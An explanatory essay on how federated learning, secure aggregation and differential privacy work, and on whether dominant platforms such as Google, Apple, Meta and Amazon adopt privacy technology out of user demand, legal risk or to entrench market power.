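# Why dominant platforms adopt privacy-preserving machine learning, and whom privacy rules favour

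## How models are trained on data that stays on phones

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate devices or organisations hold, without first copying the data to a central store. Researchers at Google coined the name. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) noted in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* that phones hold a lot of data that could improve their software, such as typed messages and photographs, but that much of it is too private or too bulky to upload. So they sent the model to the phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data and returns only the resulting changes, and a server combines the changes from many phones into a better model.

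Server-side collection is the more common arrangement. The provider collects users' queries, clicks or messages and stores them on its own machines, where its engineers use them to train models. The two methods expose users in different ways and give engineers very different material to work with.

### A round of training

A phone keyboard uses a model to suggest the next word. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that together turn the words typed so far into a probability for every word that might follow. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, trained models with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Training adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over, so that the words people typed become more probable.

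Training runs in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system they built at Google for Android phones. A phone signals that it is available only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as home Wi-Fi, so that its owner notices nothing. The server picks a few hundred available phones and sends each one the current model with instructions for training it. Each phone trains the model on its own stored text and sends back the changed parameters. Some phones drop out when somebody picks them up or unplugs them. The server continues without them, but abandons the round if too few phones send results in time. Otherwise it averages the results and starts the next round with the improved model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical training run at 500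 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, after which the company tests the model and ships it to users like any other update.

The averaging step gives the standard algorithm its name, federated averaging. It weights each phone by the amount of data the phone trained on. Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 0.40, and three phones take part:

| Phone | Sentences on the phone | Parameter after local training | Change | Change × sentences |
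|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.80 | +0.40 | 20 |
| B | 150 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 30 |
| C | 300 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 30 |
| Total | 500 | | | 80 |

The server divides 80 by 500, gets 0.16, and moves the parameter to 0.56. A plain average of the three phones' results would give 0.63, because phone A, with a tenth of the data, would count as much as phone C, with six tenths. A real system computes the weighted average for each of its millions of parameters.

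Phones have slow connections and fairly quick processors, so it makes sense for each one to take many small training steps before sending an update. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds of communication by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending an update after every step. It also worked when the data differed a lot from phone to phone, which matters because one person's typing is a poor sample of everyone's.

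Avent and colleagues call this kind of training cross-device, and it can involve up to ten billion phones and other gadgets. The server has no list of the devices, each of which will probably take part only once in a training run, and 5% or more are likely to fail in any round. Cross-silo training applies the same idea to about 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals that want a joint model for a rare disease but cannot share patient records. These participants are nearly always online, know one another, and can take part in every round. A cross-silo project needs an agreement among its partners, whereas a cross-device project needs a device fleet, meaning a large number of devices on which the firm can run its own code.

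### What an update gives away

Even when text stays on the phone, the model updates the phone sends out can reveal its content. McMahan and colleagues noted in their first paper that, for some simple models, an update reveals exactly which words the user has entered. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed the extent of this leakage using the model they extracted from the Gboard app.

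The last layer of that model has one parameter for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. Training on a sentence moves the parameters for its words in one direction and all the others in the opposite direction. An attacker who has the model from before and after training can therefore identify the words by subtracting one set of parameters from the other and checking the signs. When Suliman and Leith trained the model on "learning online is not so private", only the entries for those six words differed in sign from the rest. To recover word order, the attacker gives the trained model a first word and lets it predict the rest from the recovered set. The model tends to reproduce the user's sentences because it has just trained on them.

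They tested this on batches of 16 to 256 short sentences from a collection of American text messages, and recovered words accurately at every batch size. Adding random noise to the update helped little until there was enough to spoil the model. They used simulated updates rather than intercepting Google's traffic. The attack also requires one phone's update on its own, which in practice means access to the server. Google's 2019 design held updates only in memory until it had combined them, which helps protect them from someone who breaks in later, but not from Google itself.

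### Masks, noise and sealed processors

Secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing any single phone's update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, observed that the server needs only the totals, which in the table above are 80 and 500, and not each phone's figures. So each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Say A and B agree on 17, A and C on 45, and B and C on 8. Then A sends 20 + 17 + 45 = 82, B sends 30 − 17 + 8 = 21, and C sends 30 − 45 − 8 = −23. The masks cancel when the server adds these up, leaving 80. In the real protocol the masks cover the whole range of possible values and the sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, so a masked number looks random whatever figure it hides. The phones mask their sentence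 counts the same way. The server can then tell that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who.

Most of the difficulty comes from phones that drop out halfway. If C loses its connection after A and B have applied their masks, the 45 and the 8 never cancel and the total is wrong. The phones therefore start by exchanging encrypted fragments of their secrets, so that enough fragments together can rebuild a missing phone's masks. Every figure also carries a second mask, so the server cannot read a slow phone's figure by declaring the phone missing. The protocol still worked if up to a third of the phones dropped out, and with 1,024 phones and about a million parameters it needed 1.73 times the traffic of an unprotected upload.

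Phones cannot contact each other directly, so the server relays their keys, and a server that cheats at this stage can impersonate the other phones. Suliman and Leith concluded that a user who has to trust the server anyway gains nothing from federated learning. This seems too strong, because even if a company could subvert its own protocol, the masks still protect against an intruder or curious employee who only reads what arrives. The company also has to turn the protection on. According to Suliman and Leith, Gboard did not yet use secure aggregation in 2022, six years after the protocol appeared. The following year, Xu and colleagues reported two Gboard models trained with it.

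Even when updates are masked, their total can reveal something about one person, and so can the finished model. A keyboard model might memorise an address that only one person ever typed and suggest it to strangers. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise, with a mathematical guarantee that the result changes little whether or not any one person's data is included. In the Gboard models of Xu and colleagues, each phone first shrinks its update if it exceeds a fixed cap, which limits how far one phone can move the total. The server then adds noise in proportion to the cap. The noise has to hide each phone's contribution without obscuring what the phones have in common, which is feasible with thousands of phones but not with three.

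In that design the server adds the noise, and users have to trust the operator to do so. Each phone can instead add a little noise before secure aggregation. However, *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reported that when Google did this for Android's text-selection feature, the noise was too small to support a meaningful formal guarantee.

The newest of these protections, the trusted execution environment, is meant to remove the need to trust the operator's claims. It is a sealed part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which code it runs. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, a phone encrypts its data before upload and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs in a sealed processor, releases the decryption key only to those programs, whose source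 code is public. The policy could, for instance, allow only programs that output nothing but a differentially private model. Someone still has to read the code and judge whether it protects privacy, because the hardware proves only which program is running. Chip flaws and side channels, such as the timing of a computation, can also leak data.

In this version, the user's data leaves the phone in encrypted form. Daly and colleagues therefore propose defining federated learning by the control users keep over their data rather than by where the computation happens. This changes the term's meaning considerably, because the technique's appeal was that data stayed on the phone.

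None of these tools covers the whole problem, and regulators advise using them together. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), published by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, gives a regulator's view that a developer who finds updates could expose identifiable information should add other privacy-enhancing technologies. These technologies limit what anyone can learn about individuals while data is in use.

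### What stored logs allow

Predicting the next word on a phone keyboard is close to an ideal case for federated learning. The model is small and runs on the phone. The word the user types next is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

Most chatbots run on models far too large for a phone, so users' messages must go to the provider's servers, where the provider can store them. Training such models on phones is also unrealistic. Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for cross-device training at 10 to 20 million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. They also describe users' instructions as crucial for turning a large model into a useful assistant, and as a source of private information that the model may memorise. Google's keyboard team had already anticipated this obstacle. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage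 and colleagues expected trusted execution environments to matter more as keyboards gained generative features.

Stored conversations are valuable partly because people can read them. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) lists six tasks for which engineers normally look at raw examples, including checking that the data looks reasonable, finding out why a model fails for certain users, and spotting groups that the training data leaves out. Its main example is a keyboard bug that joins the first two words of some sentences, so that "Good day" becomes a single unknown word. The team can see from its statistics that the share of unknown words has jumped. With server logs, an engineer would open a few examples and find the fault in minutes, but in a federated system the text stays on users' phones, where engineers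 can't read it.

They worked around this by training a second model, with differential privacy, that generates typical unknown words. They tested it on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Without the bug, the top words were "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the bug at a 10% rate, the top entries were "i have" and "i am", pairs of common words that should not appear in a list of unknown words. The method can therefore catch this sort of bug, but it requires another training run across the phones to find what engineers could have seen by looking briefly at the logs.

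Labelling is harder to replace, because a federated system cannot send users' text to human raters. A chatbot provider can pay people to read old conversations and mark the bad answers, then have them do it again next year under different guidelines. Augenstein and colleagues suggested synthetic examples as a substitute, but these would have to be much more faithful than the ones that exposed the bug. Spain's data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also point out in a joint paper (AEPD and EDPS, *TechDispatch Federated Learning*, 2025) that nobody in a federated system can check data quality by comparing records from different sources or inspecting the training data as a whole.

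Logs that a company gathered to run one service can later train another that nobody had thought of at the time. A federated update is useful only for the model it came from, and only until the server applies it. The underlying text may still be on the phones, but Bonawitz and colleagues advised app developers to limit how much they store and to delete old data after a set period. Engineers with a new idea can test it on public data and then send a new training task to the phones, but they cannot go back to what users typed last year.

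### The two bodies of law

Data protection law also restricts reuse. The European Union's main statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A firm needs a legal ground to use such data. It may collect only what its stated purpose requires, may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose, and may not keep it in identifiable form longer than necessary. Federated learning fits the rule on limiting collection, but the GDPR still applies because it covers processing on the phone. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous.

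Competition law instead addresses the power of firms over markets. Its traditional rules forbid cartels and the abuse of a dominant position, and authorities enforce them case by case, often years after the conduct began. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, adds duties that apply in advance to a few very large companies, called gatekeepers. The European Commission has designated these companies as controlling an important route between businesses and users, such as an app store, a search engine or a phone's operating system. A company that runs a large phone platform can be subject to both the GDPR, which restricts what it may do with its users' data, and the DMA, which can require it to open some of that data, or the phone's own features, to competitors.

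## Three views of why platforms do this and whom privacy rules favour

Apple had to deal with both bodies of law at once in 2024. Under the DMA's interoperability duty, other firms can ask Apple for access to the iPhone features that its own products use. Meta had made 15 such requests by that December, and Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Apple complained they threatened its users' privacy.

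Some people accept the complaint as stated. They believe that Apple sells privacy and that Meta, which makes its money from user data, wants a way around it. Others see Apple as a dominant company that has found a respectable reason to shut out competitors. A third group thinks the harm comes from what companies do with personal data, and that the dispute is only about which companies get to do it. Each group also explains differently why platforms adopt techniques like federated learning.

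### Privacy as a quality that firms compete on

Companies compete on quality as well as price. If people prefer a phone that keeps their messages private, a company that spends money on privacy is responding to its customers, just as it does when it improves the camera. Ordinary competition would then be enough to explain federated learning, which gives phone owners a better keyboard without anyone at Google reading what they type. A company that offers both the better keyboard and privacy should win customers from one that offers only the keyboard.

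Courts and regulators have accepted that privacy can be a form of quality. Bamberger and Corren (2026), who criticise this approach, collect the main examples in *Untangling Privacy and Competition*. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it found that users of messaging apps increasingly valued privacy and security. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled on the games company Epic's challenge to Apple's App Store restrictions. The court accepted that better security and privacy set Apple's products apart from its competitors', and that this was a legitimate competitive aim.

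The argument also depends on Apple and Google being real competitors, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority doubts. When it proposed special rules for both companies in July 2025, it called them a stable duopoly and said that most people do not consider the other system when they replace their phone. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a think tank, replied that people who stay may be satisfied. It cited internal Google figures according to which 10–20% of each system's users switch at every purchase. It also calculated from older European Commission data that about 39% of smartphone sales were open to competition, counting first-time buyers and people who changed brand. According to ICLE, Google has strengthened Android's protections because of Apple's emphasis on privacy, and Apple has let users customise more because of Android's flexibility.

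These figures show that customers move, but not that privacy is the reason. Few buyers can tell whether their keyboard's model is trained on the phone or on a server, so federated learning can attract customers only through a company's general reputation. Apple works hard at its reputation, and has called its privacy and security standards "what set us apart".

Large companies also have reasons to invest in privacy that don't depend on what buyers know. Bamberger and Corren point out that large companies attract more hackers and more attention from regulators, and can better afford specialists. Regulators also advise companies to adopt privacy-enhancing technologies, as the UK guidance on federated learning does. A large company may also be better able to resist a government. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI break into a terrorist's encrypted iPhone, and a small firm might have found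 it difficult to refuse. But when the British government demanded access to encrypted iCloud data in 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users and then challenged the order.

Apple's *It's getting personal* (2024) responds to the DMA requests by setting out how the company thinks access should work. Apple says it collects only what a service strictly needs and processes data on the device wherever possible. Its best example is the fingerprint reader. The iPhone keeps fingerprints in a sealed part of the hardware that Apple itself cannot read. Since 2014, other companies' apps, such as banking apps, have been able to use the reader to check who is holding the phone, but they don't receive the fingerprint.

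Apple contrasts this with Meta's requests, which it says include messaging, notifications, the Wi-Fi networks saved on a phone, and App Intents, a system through which apps expose their data and functions. Apple says that if it granted everything as asked, Meta's apps could read a user's messages and emails, see every call, scan every photo and log passwords. Apple would then have to hand over data that it has chosen not to look at itself, and other companies might move that data to their own servers to build profiles and make money from them. Apple therefore wants regulators to apply the DMA in a way that respects the GDPR, so that companies cannot use interoperability to get round privacy law.

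ICLE also argues that if regulators forced Apple to open the iPhone as far as Android, consumers would have one fewer kind of phone to choose from. Some people prefer a closed phone and accept less freedom in return for more safety, and they would lose that option.

Apple's list is a worst case, since it assumes that every request succeeds in full. Apple says its engineers assess each request and try to design a solution, so there is usually an option between full access and none, as with the fingerprint reader. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which reported that Apple would appeal against the EU requirements, named Google, Garmin and Spotify among the companies besides Meta that had asked for access. Google's position on interoperability seems to depend on whose platform is being opened, since it asked for access to the iPhone but in 2026 cited privacy and security against an EU proposal to open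 Android to other companies' AI assistants.

### Privacy technology as a way to entrench a platform

Critics of the platforms first ask which companies can use these techniques at all. In *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos (2024) argue that companies which already control devices, such as Google and Apple, would gain the most from federated learning and lose the least. If everyone stopped collecting raw data, Google could still train its keyboard on Android phones, while a competitor that relied on server logs would have nothing to train on. Google can therefore favour a strict standard, because it would lose less than such a competitor.

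A platform that controls the operating system has a further advantage, because it decides what other companies' software may do. *The PET Paradox* (van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses, 2024) illustrates this with the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic. Academics had designed a protocol that warned people of exposure without building a central record of whom they had met. It had to run constantly in the background, which phones did not allow, so it could not work without Apple and Google, whose systems ran on 99% of smartphones in the regions concerned. The two companies built their own version, which at first gave health authorities only heavily summarised data. This made it hard for epidemiologists to work out how much exposure a person had accumulated in a day. The design gave users strong privacy, but Apple and Google had decided how much useful data epidemiologists would lose in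 exchange.

A platform can also define privacy as keeping data away from everyone else. Tile, which makes tags for finding lost keys and bags, complained to the US Congress in 2020 and 2021 that iPhone users had to search through their settings to give it constant access to their location. Users of Apple's own finding service did not have to do this. Apple replied that it wanted users to understand what they were agreeing to, and that its service kept location data on the device. Tile's complaint and Apple's reply can both be true. Apple later let other makers' trackers join its network, Find My, which uses hundreds of millions of Apple products to locate lost items. According to van Gend and colleagues, a tracker that joins is not allowed to use its maker's own network at the same time. Chipolo, a competitor whose network has about 5 million contributing devices, must therefore give up that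 network on any tracker that joins Apple's far larger one.

The most detailed study on this side of the argument is about Amazon. In 2021 the company updated the Echo and Ring devices already in people's homes to act as access points for a network called Sidewalk. Each device shares some of its owner's internet connection with nearby gadgets, such as a neighbour's smart light, and the network covers 90% of the US population. Owners might well object to carrying strangers' traffic, so Amazon encrypts it in three layers, disguises the identifiers, and promises that neither it nor the device's owner can see the contents. Van Gend and colleagues argue that these protections let Amazon turn its customers' devices into an extension of its cloud business.

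Van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses (2026) studied what this meant for the companies that make the gadgets. They found 16 that had adopted Sidewalk and interviewed 8 of them. Manufacturers had to put cryptographic keys into their products in the factory, and one said this affected production "quite severely". They also had to use chips that Amazon had approved and pass its audits, one of which examined the manufacturer's financing. Their data had to go through Amazon's cloud, even if a customer wanted it in Microsoft's. Amazon also learned about the gadgets' use of power and data and the manufacturers' use of its cloud services. Interviewees rarely mentioned privacy. One compared joining to "befriending the giant", and some had joined mainly in the hope of doing more business with Amazon.

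Some of these burdens come with any serious encryption, since someone has to put a secret key on each device. An audit of a manufacturer's finances and the compulsory use of one cloud have little to do with privacy, so they are better evidence for the researchers' case. The study covers a single network and only firms that chose to join it. Sidewalk uses encryption rather than federated learning, but in both cases a company uses its customers' devices for its own purposes, and privacy technology makes this acceptable.

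Privacy rules can also help a large company by costing its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new rule costs every company €20 million in engineers and lawyers. A platform with a billion users pays 2 cents per user, and a competitor with 5 million users pays €4. The platform may gain more than the €20 million it spent if the competitor raises its prices or leaves the market. Bamberger and Corren cite a 2015 model by the economists James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker in which the costs of privacy regulation fall disproportionately on smaller firms. The same logic applies to rules a platform writes for its own app store, except that the platform can exempt itself.

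The cost difference alone doesn't prove that anyone is misusing privacy rules. Food hygiene rules also cost a small café more per meal than a restaurant chain, and few people would abolish them for that reason. It matters more whether a cheaper rule would have protected users equally well, and whether the platform follows the rule itself.

In *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, Colville (2026) thinks Apple fails this sort of test. He works for Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. He describes a Brussels privacy conference at which Apple attacked the EU's plan to open Android, even though Google is Apple's main competitor in phones. Apple then announced that it would not release its new Siri AI in the EU, saying that the Commission would not discuss privacy-preserving solutions. Colville asks why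 Apple permits other companies' AI systems on Macs, why its own assistant does not raise the same concerns, and why the iPhone cannot let users decide what each assistant may see.

These are good questions, and the Mac comparison is especially awkward for Apple. Colville also admits that a more open system gives careless or malicious developers more opportunities. He is less convincing when he treats intense lobbying as evidence of a threat to market power, because a company sincerely worried about security would lobby hard too.

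Some officials hold a milder version of this view. Will Hayter, who ran the UK's digital markets unit, warned that privacy-enhancing technologies could increase the power of the largest companies, but said they could also help competition if authorities managed them carefully (Zekaria, 2023, *Privacy-enhancing technologies pose competition risks, head of UK's digital regulator says*). A UK submission to the OECD similarly warns that some readings of data protection law unduly favour large integrated platforms over smaller suppliers. It also recommends privacy-enhancing technologies as a way to give competitors access to data while respecting people's rights.

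### The case that both sides define privacy too narrowly

Suppose a lender wants to find people who will accept an expensive loan when they are short of money. It trains a model across millions of phones, with secure aggregation and differential privacy, and never sees anyone's messages. The lender runs the model on each phone and shows the loan to the people the model identifies. Those people are worse off even though every technical protection has worked.

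Maria Helen Murphy, a law lecturer, and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties think engineers tend to overlook this sort of harm because of how they define privacy. *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026) quotes a standard definition for cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute something together, under which each party should learn only its own output. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems about, but it covers only confidentiality, not whether anyone should compute that output.

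European law has a broader idea of privacy. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has protected people against the compilation of information that was already public. Murphy and Shrishak also worry about decisions that affect groups. A company or government may use patterns in data to treat a neighbourhood differently without identifying anybody in it, and a law built around identifiable individuals may offer little protection.

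Their main example is a system that Apple proposed for detecting images of child sexual abuse. Apple wanted to avoid scanning users' photos on its servers, as other companies do, so it planned to have the phone compute a kind of fingerprint of each photo and compare it with fingerprints of known abuse images. Part of the process would still run on Apple's servers. Critics said that the system could flag innocent photos and that attackers could fool it. They also feared that a government might use it to search for political material. Apple paused the plan in 2021 and later dropped it. In 2023 its director of user privacy said that Apple could not build such a system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

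Murphy and Shrishak argue that the system met its own specification and failed because the specification assumed that Apple and governments would behave well. This seems right about the risk of political misuse, but false alarms and attacks are ordinary engineering problems that people could notice even with a narrow definition of privacy. Murphy and Shrishak make a similar complaint about Google's since-retired plan to sort people by the topics they browsed so that advertisers could still target them, calling the plan "privacy washing".

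People also have less say over these newer tools than over older ones, such as laptop camera covers and encryption software, which they chose to use themselves. Federated learning and differential privacy run where users can't see them, in systems that only a few large companies can afford to operate. Murphy and Shrishak thus partly agree with the critics of platform power. But they would not be satisfied if fifty small companies could run the same systems, because those companies could also use them to predict and steer people's behaviour.

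Bamberger and Corren make the corresponding argument about competition law. They define privacy as freedom from surveillance and divide competition cases by whether the usual remedy would increase or reduce it.

| Competition problem | Usual remedy | Likely effect on privacy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company combines data from several services | Restrict the combination | Better | Google's purchase of Fitbit, 2020 |
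| Competitors lack the leader's data | Make the leader share it | Worse | US search case against Google, 2025 |
| Users cannot easily leave a service with poor privacy | Restore competition | Better, in theory | Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, 2014 |
| A platform's privacy rules shut out competitors | Relax the rules | Worse | Tile's complaint about Apple |

It is fairly rare for action by competition authorities to improve privacy. One example is Google's purchase of Fitbit, for which Google had to promise to keep health data from Fitbit's trackers separate from the data it uses for advertising. More often, authorities try to help competitors by giving them the same data. More companies then hold people's personal information, often for purposes those people never agreed to, and any of these companies may lose or misuse it. The economist Jan Krämer has modelled how even a user's right to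 take data from one service to another may lead companies to collect more data from new customers.

A US court faced this conflict in a dispute between hiQ Labs and LinkedIn. hiQ gathered information about people's jobs from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn tried to block it, saying it wanted to protect its members. The court sided with hiQ in 2017, partly because hiQ would probably have gone out of business without the data. The court also noted that LinkedIn let other companies use members' data without their knowledge. This made LinkedIn's motives questionable, but Bamberger and Corren argue that the block still improved privacy because it left fewer companies collecting the data.

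Bamberger and Corren also find that authorities tend to lose sight of privacy even where competition could improve it. In the WhatsApp case, the European Commission began by treating privacy as something people look for in a messaging app. It then considered whether Facebook might use WhatsApp data to target advertisements, and saw no problem because many other companies sold targeted advertising. That might reassure advertisers, but it does little for people who chose WhatsApp to avoid being tracked. Germany's competition authority did better when it stopped Facebook from combining data from different services without consent. Bamberger and Corren still object that its reasoning relied partly on harm to competitors, because the practice gave Facebook an unfair advantage in advertising.

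They conclude that competition law is an "anti-privacy framework" and that legislators should instead directly limit what data companies may collect, combine and use. One example is a bill in the US Congress to ban advertising targeted with personal data. A limit on use could apply to the lender in the example above even though no data left the phones, and it would apply to small companies as well as large ones.

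The phrase "anti-privacy framework" seems too sweeping. Bamberger and Corren analyse prominent cases in detail, but these cases do not establish how competition law affects privacy overall, and their own table of cases would include some successes. Their claim that fewer companies means less surveillance also seems to conflict with their definition of privacy, because one company that holds all of a person's data may be able to predict more about that person than twenty companies that each hold a little. Some uses of data also do the user no obvious harm, such as training a keyboard to suggest "birthday" after "happy", whoever does the training.

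### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy people should give up for a wider choice of products. But much of it depends on facts that one can check:

- What do Google, Apple and Meta train with federated learning, and what do they still collect on their servers? If they have given up collecting data that was valuable to them, it is easier to believe that they are competing on privacy. If they use the technique for keyboards and go on storing searches and clicks, it has cost them little.
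- Does a larger device fleet make privacy cheaper? Differential privacy works better with more phones, and the entrenchment argument depends on whether this advantage keeps growing with size or levels off at a number that smaller companies can reach.
- Does control of the operating system matter more than the number of devices? Meta's apps run on a huge number of phones, but Apple and Google decide what those apps may do in the background.
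- What can rivals without a device fleet do? They are in much less trouble if they can find willing users, work with partners or buy the technology from someone else.
- How does privacy law treat on-device training and server-side collection? Calvi and colleagues fear that the most powerful companies will use privacy technology to escape the GDPR altogether. This can happen only if the law treats what leaves the phone, or the finished model, as anonymous.
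- What did the GDPR do to competition between large and small firms? It put the theory about raising rivals' costs to a practical test, because companies of every size had to comply.
- Do Apple and Google follow the privacy rules that they set for other firms' advertising? A platform that exempts itself has a weaker claim to be acting for its users.
- How much useful information is left in Google's search data once it is anonymous enough to share with competitors? If very little survives, sharing will not do much for competition. If a lot survives, people may still be identifiable, as Google says they are.

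## What Google, Apple and Meta use federated learning for, and what they still collect

Google, Apple and Meta have each built a system for training models across millions of phones. Google and Apple have used theirs mostly for small features that depend on what people type, say or photograph. All three companies still collect data on their servers, and Google and Meta still rely on that data for search and advertising.

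The table lists uses that Google and Apple have made public, by the year a description appeared. Daly and colleagues list most of the Google entries. The "Hey Siri" entry comes from *Federated Learning of User Authentication Models* (2020), which says Apple had not published the details.

| Year | Company | Use | What the phones helped to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Next-word prediction in Gboard | Model |
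| 2019 | Google | Emoji suggestions in Gboard | Model |
| 2019 | Apple | Voice recognition for "Hey Siri" | Model |
| 2020 | Google | Suggested replies in Google's messaging app | Model |
| 2021 | Google | Text selection on Android | Model |
| 2021 | Apple | Keyboard predictions and corrections | Model |
| 2021 | Apple | Siri's speech recognition, news recommendations | Settings |
| 2022 | Google | Detecting the phrase that wakes its assistant | Model |
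| 2023 | Apple | Choosing cover pictures in Photos | Statistics |
| 2024 | Google | Finding new words that people type in Gboard | Statistics |
| 2025 | Apple | Choosing which app handles a Siri request | Model |
| 2025 | Apple | Trends in the use of Apple Intelligence, its AI features | Statistics |
| 2025 | Google | Trends in the use of generative AI | Statistics |

Where the last column has "statistics", the phones sent back protected counts or summaries, and the company did not train a shared model across the phones. For example, Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains how the company learns which sights people photograph most at popular places, so that Photos can pick a good picture to represent a trip.

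Finding new words without storing what people type takes Google a lot of work. Its keyboard, Gboard, makes wrong corrections when a word is missing from its dictionary, but what people type can include addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that protects this information by having phones report words one letter at a time. Once the server has found that many words begin with "COV", a phone whose owner has typed "COVID-19" reports only "COVI", hidden among random alternatives. The server keeps the most common beginnings and collects the next letter from a new group of phones. Google ran this with 15 million users of US English and found words such as "srry" and "dragonborn". The words it found made up 16.8% of the unknown words that a test group typed.

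Apple built its system to improve Siri's speech recognition. Siri is more likely to recognize an unusual name if it can use the user's contacts, and an iPhone also holds the places someone visits, their searches and the words they type. Apple's engineers could not see this data, so they had phones test different values for about 30 settings that control how Siri uses it, and report only how well each combination worked (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*). In the requests that included words from the user's own vocabulary, about 3.9% of the total, the share of words Siri got wrong fell from 24.4% to 20.1%.

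Siri was also sending speech to Apple's servers at the time. To check their results from federated tuning, which used data Apple did not collect, Paulik and colleagues had people listen to and transcribe several thousand anonymised requests from this traffic.

By 2025 Apple was also using federated learning to update a model that it had trained on server data. The model chooses an app when someone asks Siri to play music without naming one, and it was out of date because people's habits had changed. Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, retrained it on phones and tested the result for two weeks on about 15 million devices. Siri had to ask people which app they wanted 15.6% less often, and the rate at which it completed tasks rose by 0.07%. This test compared fresh data with old data, so it doesn't show that training on phones works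 better than training on a server. When Ji and colleagues simulated both methods with the same data, the federated model was right 85.2% of the time and the server-trained one 85.6%, so Apple can avoid collecting a record of which apps people use with only a small loss of accuracy.

Meta owns no phone operating system. Its federated learning system, Papaya, dates from 2022. According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), each phone trains when it can and sends its update when it finishes, so the server doesn't have to wait for slow phones. Trusted execution environments on the server then combine the updates. Meta reported tests across nearly 100 million devices. A company can evidently run federated learning on this scale from inside its apps, although those apps are still subject to whatever limits Apple and Google set.

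### Four possible motives

Companies seldom explain why they adopted a technique, and the reasons they give tend to make them look good. But different motives should lead to different behaviour.

| Motive | What one would expect a company to do |
|---|---|
| Learn from data too sensitive to collect | Start with typed text, speech and photos, and carry on collecting other data as before |
| Reduce legal risk | Expand when privacy law tightens, and begin with the server data that causes the most legal trouble |
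| Marketing | Choose features that buyers notice, advertise them heavily, and do little about protections nobody sees |
| Disadvantage rivals | Keep the method secret, or press for rules that stop others from collecting raw data |

The first motive fits best. Paulik and colleagues say they set out to improve Siri with data they could not see, and Sun and colleagues say they chose their method because typed text is sensitive. Nearly everything in the table involves what is on a phone or how its owner uses it.

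Services also differ in whether the company needs to receive the user's data to provide them. A search engine can't answer a query without receiving it, so Google gets search data just by running the service. A keyboard works without sending anyone's messages to Google, and many people would regard one that did as spyware. Google has applied federated learning to its keyboard but still keeps search logs.

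Those logs are so extensive that competitors went to court for a share of them, or at least benefited when the US government did. Google has also told users of its Gemini app that human reviewers may read some of their conversations, and that it keeps reviewed conversations for up to three years. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements it shows them. For Google and Meta, federated learning has mostly added a source of information to those they already had.

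Privacy has still cost these companies something. Advertisers would pay a lot to know what hundreds of millions of people type to their friends, and Google has spent ten years building a complicated system to improve its keyboard without reading those messages. But a company can forgo data it has never collected much more easily than data that already supports its business.

Legal risk is a weaker explanation for Google's use of federated learning. Google's researchers published their method in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR and more than two years before it applied. They may well have anticipated the law, which the EU had been debating since 2012. But Google later used the same methods for American and Indian English as for French and German. According to Zhang and colleagues, by 2023 every new federated language model for Gboard had to use differential privacy,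 whichever country it was for. A company mainly worried about lawsuits would also have started with advertising, which has caused Google and Meta some of their worst legal problems in Europe.

The legal motive is hard to separate from the first one, though. Typed messages are "too sensitive to collect" partly because a company that collected them could expect lawsuits. A lawyer and an engineer at Google might have supported the same project for different reasons.

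Marketing is a poor explanation for most of the entries in the table. Few people choose a phone for its text selection, and Apple said so little about "Hey Siri" that other researchers could not tell how it worked. Google was slow to adopt secure aggregation, which suggests it thought "your text stays on your phone" was a good enough message. But it later added secure aggregation and differential privacy to its language models, though hardly any customers would have noticed if it hadn't.

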